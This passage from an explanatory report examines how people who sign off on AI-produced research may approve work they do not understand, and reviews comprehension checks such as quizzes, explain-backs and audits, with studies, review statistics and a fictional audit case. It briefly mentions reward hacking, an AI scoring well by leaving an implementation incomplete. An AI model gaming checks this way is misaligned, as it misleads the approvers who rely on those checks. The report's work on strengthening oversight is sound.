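# Comprehension checks for researchers who sign off on AI-produced research

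## How approval of AI-produced research becomes hollow

AI systems now write most of the new code at several companies that develop them, and they run a growing share of the experiments. People still approve the results. An engineer approves a change to a shared codebase, a team lead releases an evaluation that other teams will rely on, or a scientist agrees to submit a paper. Each of these is a sign-off, which is a named person's approval that permits others to merge, release, publish or build on a piece of research. The approver is the person or team who gives the sign-off.

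Hollow approval is sign-off by someone who does not understand the work well enough to recognize a reason to refuse it. The work may be sound, but the approver would have signed just as readily if it were not, so the signature is not evidence of soundness.

A comprehension check is any procedure that requires the approver to demonstrate understanding of the work, rather than just declare it by, for example, ticking a box that reads "I have reviewed this". Such checks take three forms. In a question gate, the approver must pass a written quiz about the specific piece of work before the approval takes effect. In an explain-back, the approver explains the work in their own words to a person or an AI that can ask follow-up questions. In tutored approval, an AI teaches the approver about the work beforehand, ideally followed by a test that the approver takes without AI help. *Comprehension Audits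 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes the most detailed published design, an explain-back before independent auditors. Nobody had piloted it at that point.

### What a signature certifies

The ethics of scientific authorship includes a fairly developed account of what researchers promise when they put their names on a piece of research. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) begins with a scientist in the near future who has handed a project to an AI research agent, a system that can plan and carry out research tasks without direct supervision. In the two weeks since, the agent has directed other agents and robots, collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, is pleased with it, makes some revisions and approves it for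 submission.

Resnik and his co-authors argue that the AI agent cannot share responsibility for that paper. They say that to be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty in the matter. Current AI systems meet only the first condition, so the human scientist bears all the responsibility. The scientist must oversee the agent as if it were a graduate student whose mistakes need catching, disclose what it did, and answer for the work after publication, which includes helping others reproduce it, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

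That list doesn't mention understanding, but two of the duties require it. A scientist who can't follow an analysis can't give a graduate student critical feedback on it or help a colleague who has failed to reproduce it. Disclosure is the exception, because a scientist can truthfully report every use of an agent without understanding any of the output. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, finds a related gap in journal policy, under which researchers report whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped.

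Resnik and colleagues also tie the duty of oversight to US federal rules, which allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent. They hold that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would count as reckless, though they concede that such a charge would be unprecedented and that the line between reckless and negligent use still needs to be drawn. Even then, the standard requires only review, and a person can review a whole document without understanding it. Resnik went further in remarks to the journal *Science*, relayed by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo in *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*. He said that people cannot take moral responsibility for what they do not understand, and that a paper whose AI-produced work no human can understand should stay unpublished. In the same article, the bioethicist Brian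 Earp suggests that an AI-produced paper could have at least one human "certifying author" who verifies the final results. This is close to Pennock's earlier proposal in *AI and Responsible Authorship* that the core of authorship is less writing the text than authorizing it as a fair representation of the evidence.

The publishing norms in *AI and authorship* make human authors solely accountable and require them to verify data, code, statistical claims and conclusions. In *Ensure accountability*, the publisher Frontiers tells researchers to review the logic of AI-written code line by line and to test it on cases with known answers. But an editor who receives a signed declaration that the author made these checks has only the author's word for it.

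Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that the sciences do not in fact require authors to be answerable, and that ethics will have to drop the requirement, substantially revise authorship practice to keep it, or settle for "local" responsibility, where each author answers only for their own intellectual contribution. This may well be right about credit, but an approver's name is there because other people will rely on the work, and an approval that nobody can answer for gives them no reason to. The idea of local responsibility does carry over to sign-off, because a large piece of research may need several approvers who each understand a part.

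### How far laboratories have delegated the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to figures that Bodkin and colleagues collected, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Google's figure counts AI-generated code that its engineers have approved.

Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic figures from September 2026 that cover more than code. In August 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, "led" 26% of its AI research and development, and more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or above. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. AI leads a task when it completes most of it end to end from a high-level request, while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The definition doesn't require the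 human to understand the outputs. Someone can supervise and correct course by looking only at results and sending the agent back whenever a number looks wrong.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, and a second-hand summary of its review on the website Globaia gives a more restrained picture. According to the summary, AI development sped up mainly because AI assisted researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. If so, humans still approve the most important work, and it is still worth asking what they understand of it.

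AI laboratories publish little that would show whether researchers understand the AI-produced work they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic report productivity, task success and how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing to a measure of understanding, but an inadequate one, because it counts an engineer who read the code the same as one who reran the job after a failure.

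In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and adds, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X under the name roon, wrote in 2026 that staff had no real choice but to have one instance of Astra, OpenAI's model, read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. These statements come from three people at two companies, and all three appear in a paper by Bodkin and colleagues, who argue for a remedy and had reason to pick striking examples.

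A document by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, is better evidence of ordinary practice. Cherny describes steps of AI adoption and places Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues say that the safeguards at step 3 are automated reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and that people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, the AI itself starts most of the agents.

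### Review in open-source AI projects

Approval is easier to measure in public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a set of code changes that somebody submits for approval before it enters a shared codebase. Their sample covers 224 organisations. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers and only the repositories on AI topics from 45 broader organisations, which came to 2,135 repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect had appeared, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. To make the periods comparable, they counted only merges, reviews and comments within eight weeks of submission.

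They classed a pull request as AI work if an AI tool had left a trace, such as a standard footer in the commit, a bot account as the author or a telltale branch name. About 17% of pull requests had such a trace by the second quarter of 2026. They grouped 42 accounts separately as "fleet operators" because each had merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter.

Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of submitted code rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and by 202% among those with detected AI use. The table shows how review changed. A pull request counts as reviewed if at least one human other than its author formally reviewed it, and the comment rate covers only reviewed pull requests.

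| Merged pull requests | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

Reviewers kept reviewing ordinary pull requests. Pull requests with AI traces had a lower review rate, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanishes when the analysis weights repositories by their number of active contributors. The gap may reflect which projects use AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code.

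Comments per thousand lines fell much more, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for ordinary pull requests among AI-marked pull requests and 46% among the rest. This was partly because the changes under review got longer. Dividing the paper's monthly line counts by its counts of reviewed pull requests shows that the average reviewed change without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while AI-marked changes averaged about 770 in June 2026. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to about 1.1, and the figure is nearly the same with and without AI traces. Some of the extra length may be material that nobody would read closely, because the study also counted machine-generated and copied-in files.

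The decline in human review is starkest among high-volume accounts. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026, while the accounts' share of merged work rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The decline is smaller in repositories that were active throughout, where the quarterly median fell to 40%. Bodkin and colleagues define the group by volume alone and draw no conclusion about how much AI these accounts use.

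Detected AI use is a lower bound on actual use, because some tools leave no trace by default and a common way of combining commits erases the traces that others leave. The "no AI detected" group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which might be why its comment rate drifted down towards that of the AI-marked group. Open-source projects also differ from the closed laboratories that most concern Bodkin and colleagues. Comments are also only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can understand a change completely and have nothing to say about it, or quibble over variable names without understanding what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a falling comment rate does not prove that reviewers understand less, and that a stable rate would not prove that they understand the code. The study does show that approvals continued at much the same rate while the amount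 of code behind each one grew and the visible scrutiny per line fell, but it cannot show how many of those approvals were hollow.

### Time, expertise and misplaced confidence

People approve work they do not understand for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The simplest cause is a lack of time to review work that the approver could otherwise understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. It also describes approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Computers can help us to do science*, the astronomer Stevance (2026) estimates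 that comparing by eye the before-and-after images from one night of a sky survey would take her a year. She has to delegate that work, but she adds that funding deadlines, conferences and expiring contracts put time pressure on researchers in every field. More training does not help an approver who lacks time, and a quiz only reveals the shortage. The organisation has to ask for fewer approvals, divide the work into smaller pieces or protect time for review.

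Other approvers could not follow the work even with a free month. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, produced largely by an unreleased model. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the columnist tried to read the one on a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. Several of the papers have since been retracted or amended. In such cases the approver needs teaching, the work needs a different approver, or the approval has to wait. OpenAI chose to wait with its claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until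 it is convinced that the proof is correct. Mathematicians object to the secrecy, with some reason, but the committee is avoiding hollow approval by refusing to vouch for a proof it has not yet followed.

Researchers can also lose expertise, or never develop it. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) warns that researchers who outsource literature review, data collection and analysis may not gain the familiarity needed for interpretation. A randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin found that using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library that was new to them.

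Misplaced confidence is harder to spot, because the approver has the time and the knowledge but sees no need to use them. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers using coding agents similarly treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Citations are poor evidence of accuracy. Stevance notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers containing over 100 invented citations.

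Even a formal certificate can mislead. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution, but a reader who accepted the paper because of the certificate would have accepted a written proof that the certificate didn't cover.

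An overconfident approver will not use extra hours or ask for a lesson, and will sign a declaration of understanding in good faith. It can help to ask a question that the approver expects to answer but cannot, and this is the best reason to have people demonstrate their understanding.

In practice, one cause can lead to another. Approvers who are short of time rely on fluent writing and passing tests because these are quick to check. Over time, this reliance erodes the skill they need to notice when those signals are misleading. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the machine improves. A team that lacks only time this year may therefore also lack expertise by next year, and extra hours will no longer be enough.

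## Deciding what the approver must understand

The easiest way to find out whether approvers understand a piece of work is to ask them and accept their answer. An organisation that wants stronger evidence must decide, before it writes any questions, which aspects the approver has to understand, how deeply, and whether one person has to understand them all. It must also decide whether to allow AI help and whether understanding gained after the approval counts.

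### How well people judge their own understanding

The evidence on how well people judge their own understanding is mixed. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a similar disconnect among scientists who use AI coding tools. Their confidence in evaluating the code was almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported making (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33). Both figures rest on self-reports, though, and the number of kinds of check doesn't measure how well the scientists did them.

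*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the approver's situation. In it, 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about how the program should behave, were correct. Their accuracy was 74% on correct assertions but 49% on incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both. Low-quality explanations made their judgements worse and raised their confidence.

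*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap from a much smaller study of students and academic staff. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% answered correctly, while the share who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. The gap may partly come from comparing different groups, because 47.8% corresponds to 11 of all 23 participants, while only those who had used ChatGPT on the problem rated their belief.

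Other studies found that people judge themselves fairly well. The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) on average slightly underestimated their scores on a six-item test. Their confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the group that had AI and no other intervention, participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones in about 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who had written code with an agent or a chatbot could generally predict how well they would answer questions about it.

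*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that developers' ratings of their own comprehension roughly agreed with how quickly they worked through small artificial changes to the code. But in 18 of 33 cases, developers rated their comprehension of self-written and AI-generated code equally, even though all of them said afterwards that they generally understand generated code less well.

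An examiner can use an approver's self-rating to decide where to ask questions, but it is a poor basis for a sign-off. Confidence seems to become an unreliable sign of understanding when the AI's output is wrong, which is when an approval matters most. A likely reason, given in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), is that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. Unlike a research participant, an approver also has a motive to overstate their understanding, since admitting confusion may delay a colleague's release.

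### Which aspects, and how deeply

The audit design by Bodkin and colleagues contains the most concrete published standard for what an approver must understand. They apply it to a contribution, a unit of research work with one purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions, however many code changes or agent runs it took. They divide knowledge of a contribution into three tiers.

| Tier | Aspects | What the people responsible must be able to do |
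|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, software implementation, process | Answer any question about how the parts work and fail, how the team tested them, and why it made its main choices |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Show that they gave due consideration to the results, how they obtained them and any anomalies |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour | Nothing beyond the understanding of deep learning that prevails in the industry |

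The limited tier makes the standard feasible. Developers train a neural network rather than writing out its behaviour, and nobody can yet fully explain why a large one behaves as it does, so no team could meet a stricter rule. But the rule sets no fixed minimum, so the requirement would fall if the industry came to understand its models less well.

It is harder to see why findings and analysis need only familiarity. People who build on an evaluation mostly rely on its conclusions and may never open its code. The limited tier already covers why a model scored as it did, and there is good reason not to ask approvers about that. But people choose how to get a reported number from the runs and which runs to leave out, so a team can know these things as thoroughly as it knows its own software. Where the main product is a conclusion, an organisation should move the analysis into the deep tier.

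Comprehension checks also need separate questions about how the work was done and how the result works. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assesses whether developers can coherently explain how they worked with a coding agent, and separately whether their explanation of the solution matches the code they committed. Someone may remember every decision they made while steering an agent and still be wrong about what the finished program does.

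### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

Bodkin and colleagues built on the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a minimum standard that Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Position*. The threshold is the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role, working with AI assistance, must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. A person below it can still click "approve" but can no longer govern the work.

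They break this understanding into three capacities:

- **Verification** is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps in AI output, even when it reads well.
- **Reconstruction** is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary.
- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or escalate.

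A person needs all three, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. They do not need to be able to do the whole job by hand. For instance, a software developer can forget a language's syntax but must be able to reason about how the program fails and which conditions must always hold.

Bodkin and colleagues list subjects a team must know, while Lin and colleagues list what a person must be able to do with that knowledge. Boundary awareness matters most for a sign-off because it is the ability to withhold approval. The audit rubrics have no separate item for it, so an examiner using them should add a question such as "What result would have made you withhold approval?"

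Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. In their account, AI assistance compensates for gaps in a person's understanding until something unusual happens and the person can't work out which assumption failed. This explains why a loss of understanding might be discovered suddenly, but it doesn't show that there is a critical level. If unusual events were rare, a slow, steady decline would also go unnoticed until one occurred.

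Nobody has measured the threshold. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a schematic curve but give no value on any scale. They reply to critics who call the idea too abstract to use that they made it abstract so each field could fill in the details. In their template for doing this, an institution states what people must continue to understand, how to test it without live assistance, and what failure would look like. For software engineering, their suggested tests include diagnosing a deliberately inserted bug, and their warning sign is that people stop debugging and hand the problem back to the AI.

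These tests could measure the capacities, but to find a threshold, researchers would also have to give approvers work with known faults and compare each person's test score with the share of faults they found. If that share dropped sharply below some score, the result would support the theory. If it fell smoothly, any pass mark would be a policy decision about how many missed faults to tolerate. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), which proposes a similar "surrender threshold", recommends logging people's unaided performance over time. A steady fall in that performance would be a warning even if the threshold were unknown.

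### One person or the whole team

Bodkin and colleagues require that, for every important aspect of a contribution, at least one of the people responsible can adequately answer questions about it. They think it unreasonable to expect one person to know everything about a large collaborative project, so different people may answer different questions, and the team does not have to assign topics in advance. If an expert leaves, the people who keep extending that person's work must acquire the missing knowledge by a deadline. The suggested deadline for important systems is two months.

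This suits the people who directed the work, whom the audit examines, but someone else often signs off. If a release manager signs on behalf of six specialists, the specialists may together understand every part while the manager understands none. Dividing the knowledge among several people can also leave gaps between the parts. One researcher may know a dataset well and another the training script, yet neither may notice that the script discards a tenth of the data.

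Lin and colleagues expect the approver to know enough about the field to spot errors in logic, although they also think understanding belongs partly to the team. These positions are compatible because specialists could answer for the parts, while the named approver explains how they fit together, what the main claim depends on and who vouches for each part.

### Whether AI may help, and when the understanding must exist

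During an audit, contributors may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or write their answers. Lin and colleagues also want tests without live assistance, though they would not ban tools altogether.

Test results are hard to interpret when approvers can use AI, although a test without it may seem artificial because they will have it whenever they do the job. As Osano puts it, when AI helps, an examiner observes the person's competence plus the machine's assistance, so a good answer no longer shows how much the person contributed. Ankolekar (2026) raises a similar problem in medicine, where a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may give an explanation that only reflects the algorithm's conclusion. Organisations ask for human approval because they want a judgement that does not come from the AI, so the approver has to be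 able to make one.

The purpose of the check determines when the approver needs to have understood the work. For a quiz before approval, the approver can have learned the material that morning, because the quiz is partly meant to get them to learn it. An audit after approval is meant to establish whether they understood the work when they signed. Bodkin and colleagues therefore tell auditors to look for evidence of understanding from that time, and contributors must disclose any answer that draws on what they learned later.

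It is difficult to establish afterwards whether an approver understood an experiment when they signed off on it. Someone who understood it in June may have forgotten much of it by September, and an examiner may not be able to tell this apart from never having understood it. Notes from the time of approval help, but only if the approver wrote them. Lin and colleagues care about a later moment, when something goes wrong and a person has to step in. An approver might pass a quiz on the day of approval and be unable to help six months later, so an organisation that needs both abilities has to test twice.

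### A flawed judgement that passes

Understanding a piece of work is different from making good decisions about it. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with Case B, a fictional audit that they edited from an AI model's draft.

A three-person team has prepared an evaluation report for a release candidate model. The auditors see in the logs that the team ran one set of benchmarks twice, and that a reasoning benchmark swung by six points in the first run. The team's engineer explains that the swing was mostly in one part of the benchmark and had three plausible causes: a bug in the order in which the data loaded, competition for resources on a shared cluster, or ordinary variation between runs. The engineer reran the set with a new random seed on a reserved machine, got scores in the usual range and sent the report.

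The engineer still doesn't know the cause. Finding it would have taken about two days, the report was due that week, and the team lead agreed to leave it unexplained. The engineer argues that the reported numbers don't depend on what the cause was. But when an auditor asks what justified excluding the first run, the engineer says it was probably an outlier but that they can't justify leaving it out.

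The reasoning is weak because the second run changed both the seed and the machine, so it could not show which cause was responsible. If the benchmark really varies by six points, the second score is one more sample and the report should have given both. Any bug in the data loader would still be there.

The team passes. Under the rubric, errors of scientific judgement are not comprehension failures if people can understand and reason about the problem when someone raises it. The auditors recommend more rigorous error analysis and better tracking of unresolved issues.

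Bodkin and colleagues have good reasons for this separation. Every research project contains debatable decisions. If auditors failed teams for them, a failure would no longer show that people had lost track of their own work, and engineers would have a reason to hide their shortcuts. Auditors who failed every decision they disagreed with would in effect be running the research.

A colleague who relies on the evaluation, though, needs the number to be sound, and the engineer's ability to discuss the flaw doesn't make it more reliable. The audit's recommendations are optional, so the report can be released unchanged. A pass should therefore mean only that the people responsible understand the work. Whoever decides on the release should receive the auditor's concern about the first run separately and have to respond to it.

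It is also doubtful that the engineer understood the analysis. "I can't justify it" is an honest answer, but it does not show that the engineer knows why the second run proved so little. It would help to ask what the second run would have had to show to rule out a loading bug. An engineer who could answer that understood the analysis but made a poor decision under pressure, while one who couldn't had not understood it and should fail in the deep tier. Case B passes partly because analysis needs only "due consideration".

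### Results that people can verify without understanding

All of this may seem excessive for work that an approver can test. Scientists depend on instruments and software they could not build. If a computer has verified every line of a proof, a human who works through it may add little. Requiring deep understanding of everything would delay sound results for no benefit.

Osano's distinction between bounded and unbounded checks helps show when this objection is right. A bounded check confirms an answer with little work and without reconstructing it. Suppose an AI claims that a vector *v* is an eigenvector of a matrix *A* with eigenvalue λ, which means that multiplying *v* by *A* only rescales it, so *Av* = λ*v*. A student who doesn't know how to find such a vector can still do the multiplication and see whether the two sides match.

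An unbounded check requires roughly the competence needed to do the work. Examples include judging whether a population follows an exponential or a logistic growth curve, or whether a step in an informal proof is valid and not merely plausible. Osano cites research in which undergraduates often judged proofs poorly and could be swayed by their format and symbols. He concludes that students should delegate to AI only what they can independently verify, and the same limit makes sense for approvers.

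Many research claims combine the two kinds. These invented examples show what a bounded check can settle and what it leaves to the approver.

| Claim | Bounded check | What the approver must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A proof checker accepts a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, and what it assumes |
| New code is faster and gives the same output | Run both versions and compare | Whether the test inputs resemble real use |
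| Model B beats model A on a benchmark | Run the evaluation again | Whether the benchmark measures the ability in question, and whether either model saw the answers in training |
| A training method makes models safer | None that settles the claim | The design, the comparison, the measurements and other possible explanations |

A proof checker cannot catch a mismatch like the one between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its formal version.

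The approver also has to understand the check, especially if an AI wrote it. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions were right about the incorrect ones only half the time, so an approver cannot count on noticing a bad test. Bodkin and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its users intended, for example by leaving an implementation incomplete.

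Bounded checks can thus replace a detailed understanding of the work when the claim is narrow and passing the check comes close to proving it. The approver then needs to understand the claim, the check, and how the claim could be false even if the check passes. Bounded checks are not enough for explanations of why something happened, or for predictions that a result will hold in new conditions. They also usually can't establish that something is absent, such as a hidden flaw or a dangerous ability, because the test may not have covered the cases where it would appear.

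### How other professions examine people

Some industries test or certify the people who run or approve important systems. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test to get a licence for a particular facility, and must requalify periodically. The Federal Aviation Administration's certification standards for pilots list the knowledge, risk management and skills that a candidate must show for each task. A candidate who knows the theory can still fail for making a dangerous decision, so aviation examiners separate understanding from judgement less strictly than the auditors in Case B do.

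Bodkin and colleagues point out that these regimes deal with engineered systems whose theory is well understood, unlike modern AI. A licence certifies competence in a role and cannot show whether its holder understood a particular experiment. Examiners can also reuse and refine their questions because a reactor or an aircraft changes slowly, whereas each research contribution is new.

Two other regimes that Bodkin and colleagues mention are closer to a sign-off. Under European medicines law, a "qualified person" with prescribed education and experience certifies each batch before release. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act makes senior executives personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certification. Neither regime examines the signer on the particular batch or report; the medicines rule relies on the signer's qualifications,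 and the financial rule relies on the threat of punishment.

Bodkin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but does not clearly specify how much those people must understand.

Research organisations could borrow from both operator licensing and batch certification. They could periodically test approvers on the general knowledge their field requires, including how to respond when something goes wrong, and for each contribution test only their understanding of what is new in it.

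## Asking the approver written questions

A question gate is the easiest of the three kinds of comprehension check to automate, because software can write the quiz and mark the answers. How well a pass shows that the approver understands the research depends mostly on the questions.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a change in training made a language model more honest. The original model gave deceptive answers to 48 of 400 test questions (12%), and the retrained model to 28 of 400 (7%). A script classified each answer as deceptive or honest, but it couldn't parse 20 of the retrained model's answers and counted them all as honest. It parsed all of the original model's answers. If all 20 were deceptive, the retrained model would also have given 48 deceptive answers, which is no improvement. The report's abstract doesn't mention the unparsed answers, and a research lead has to decide whether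 to sign off on the report.

### Two question gates for code

Two software developers have published question gates designed for code. A team would have to adapt them before using them on a research report like this one.

dkamm's *PR Quiz* (2025) starts when a reviewer approves a pull request on GitHub. It sends the changes to an AI model, by default OpenAI's o4-mini, which returns multiple-choice questions. The reviewer answers them on a temporary web page and cannot merge the code without passing. The default settings allow ten minutes and three attempts, though a team can choose to allow unlimited attempts. The tool skips changes of fewer than 100 lines, and it leaves out machine-generated files.

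Commit Comprehension Gate (2026) questions the person who wrote the code instead. IslandBytes, its developer, explains in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* that the tool sends the changes to Claude when someone opens a pull request. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, which the tool posts as a comment. The merge stays blocked until the author answers all three correctly. Authors can retry as often as they like, and they get new questions whenever they change the code.

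It matters whom the tool questions. In the July 2025 discussion of dkamm's *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, one developer described a bug in code written by a colleague who had since been laid off. Its two reviewers still worked at the company, but neither could explain what the code did. A quiz for the author would not have helped. In the honesty example, the gate should question the research lead, even if someone else directed the agent.

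The 100-line minimum would also need to change, because the length of a change is a poor guide to whether it deserves a quiz. The flaw in the honesty report could come from a single line that sets the verdict to "honest" when the script finds no verdict.

### What the question writer sees

PR Quiz gives the AI that writes its questions only the code changes and the comments on them. In the launch discussion, dkamm suggested that the questions would improve if the AI also had the whole codebase, the design documents and the team's discussions.

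Even that may be too little for research. An AI that saw only the honesty report could not ask about unparseable answers. If it also saw the script, it could ask what happens to such answers, but it would need the run's output to know that there were 20, all from the retrained model. The question writer for an experiment therefore needs the plan, the scoring code, the counts for each group including failures, and a list of any runs the report leaves out.

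All of this goes to whichever company provides the AI model, so these checks may be unsuitable for some unpublished work. PR Quiz sends code to OpenAI, but dkamm says a team could easily modify it to use a self-hosted model.

### Weak and strong questions

These are six questions that a gate could ask about the honesty report.

| Question | Where the answer is | Does it expose the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
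| By how much did deceptive answers fall? | In the abstract | No. The approver repeats the doubtful figure |
| How many answers did each model give? | In the abstract | No. "400" hides the fact that the script could read only 380 from the retrained model |
| What would happen to the improvement if 20 more of the retrained model's answers were deceptive? | In the abstract, after adding 20 to 28 | No. The approver need not know that 20 answers are in doubt |
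| What did the script do with answers it could not parse, and how many came from each model? | In the script and the output of the run | Yes |
| Which answers would you read yourself before accepting the improvement, and what would change your conclusion? | In the output, with some reasoning | Yes, if the approver has found the 20 answers |
| What check could tell a real improvement from a scoring failure, and did the team run it? | Partly in the record of what the team ran | Yes. Nobody read the 20 answers |

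The third question is less demanding than it looks. It asks what would overturn the result but gives the approver the number they should have to find themselves, which the fifth question leaves out.

An approver who does find the 20 answers might dismiss them as only 5% of the total. But the reported improvement is also only 20 answers. By a standard test for comparing two proportions, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time if the training had no effect. If just 4 of the answers the approver found were deceptive, the comparison would be 48 against 32, and that probability would rise to about 6%, above the usual 5% limit. An examiner could ask the approver to do this calculation.

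Multiple-choice questions also need plausible wrong options. For the question about unparseable answers, the wrong options could be that the script dropped the answers, counted them as deceptive or passed them to a person. All three are reasonable ways to handle such answers, so an approver cannot tell which option is right without looking. Someone relying on common sense would probably choose "dropped them" and be wrong.

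A team can check whether its questions are too easy by giving the quiz to someone who has read only the abstract. Balepur and colleagues ran a similar test for *(Im)Paired Programming*, in which two students answered 12 questions about code they had not seen. They got 38% right, where guessing would give 50%, so the options did not give the answers away. In the quiz on the honesty report, someone who had read only the abstract would get the first three questions right, so the team should replace them.

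### Which questions reveal missing understanding

Most of the evidence on what makes a revealing question comes from programming students. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey tested people on their own code. Computing teachers have studied testing students on their own code, using "questions about learners' code", which students receive about a program they have just submitted. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) explains that these questions can address the program's text, what it does when it runs, or what it is for.

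Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, asked 291 engineering students two or three questions about a short program they had written to average rainfall figures. The questions were simple, but students had only one attempt, and 27% got at least one wrong. Students who could not say which line might send the program to its error handling, or what a particular line was for, earned fewer points in the course overall, but those who could not identify their own variable names did no worse than the others. Only ten students missed the question about a line's purpose, so that result is tentative.

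The paper also summarises a study by Santos and colleagues in which Java students correctly answered more than 80% of questions about a program's text but fewer than half of the questions about how it ran. The students were fairly confident in both kinds of answer. Their success on the same type of question varied widely between programs, so a pass mark that suits one contribution may be too lenient or too strict for the next.

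In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen had students write their answers instead of choosing from a list. About a third struggled to explain their code. In one exercise, 95% could name the two inputs of a function they had written, but a third could not say where the values came from. Written answers rule out lucky guesses and show what a person has misunderstood, but they are harder to mark. When two of the researchers classified the same sample of answers, they agreed on 86%. A written answer may also be too vague to judge without a follow-up question. An examiner can ask one in conversation, as an AI does in *Explain Your Code* (2026).

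Balepur and colleagues studied people who had not written their code themselves, which is closer to the position of an approver. They randomly assigned 54 computing students to build a small web game with either an AI agent that edited the code directly or an AI chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students then answered 12 questions about their code, of which they could see only the snippets included in the questions.

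| Kind of question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
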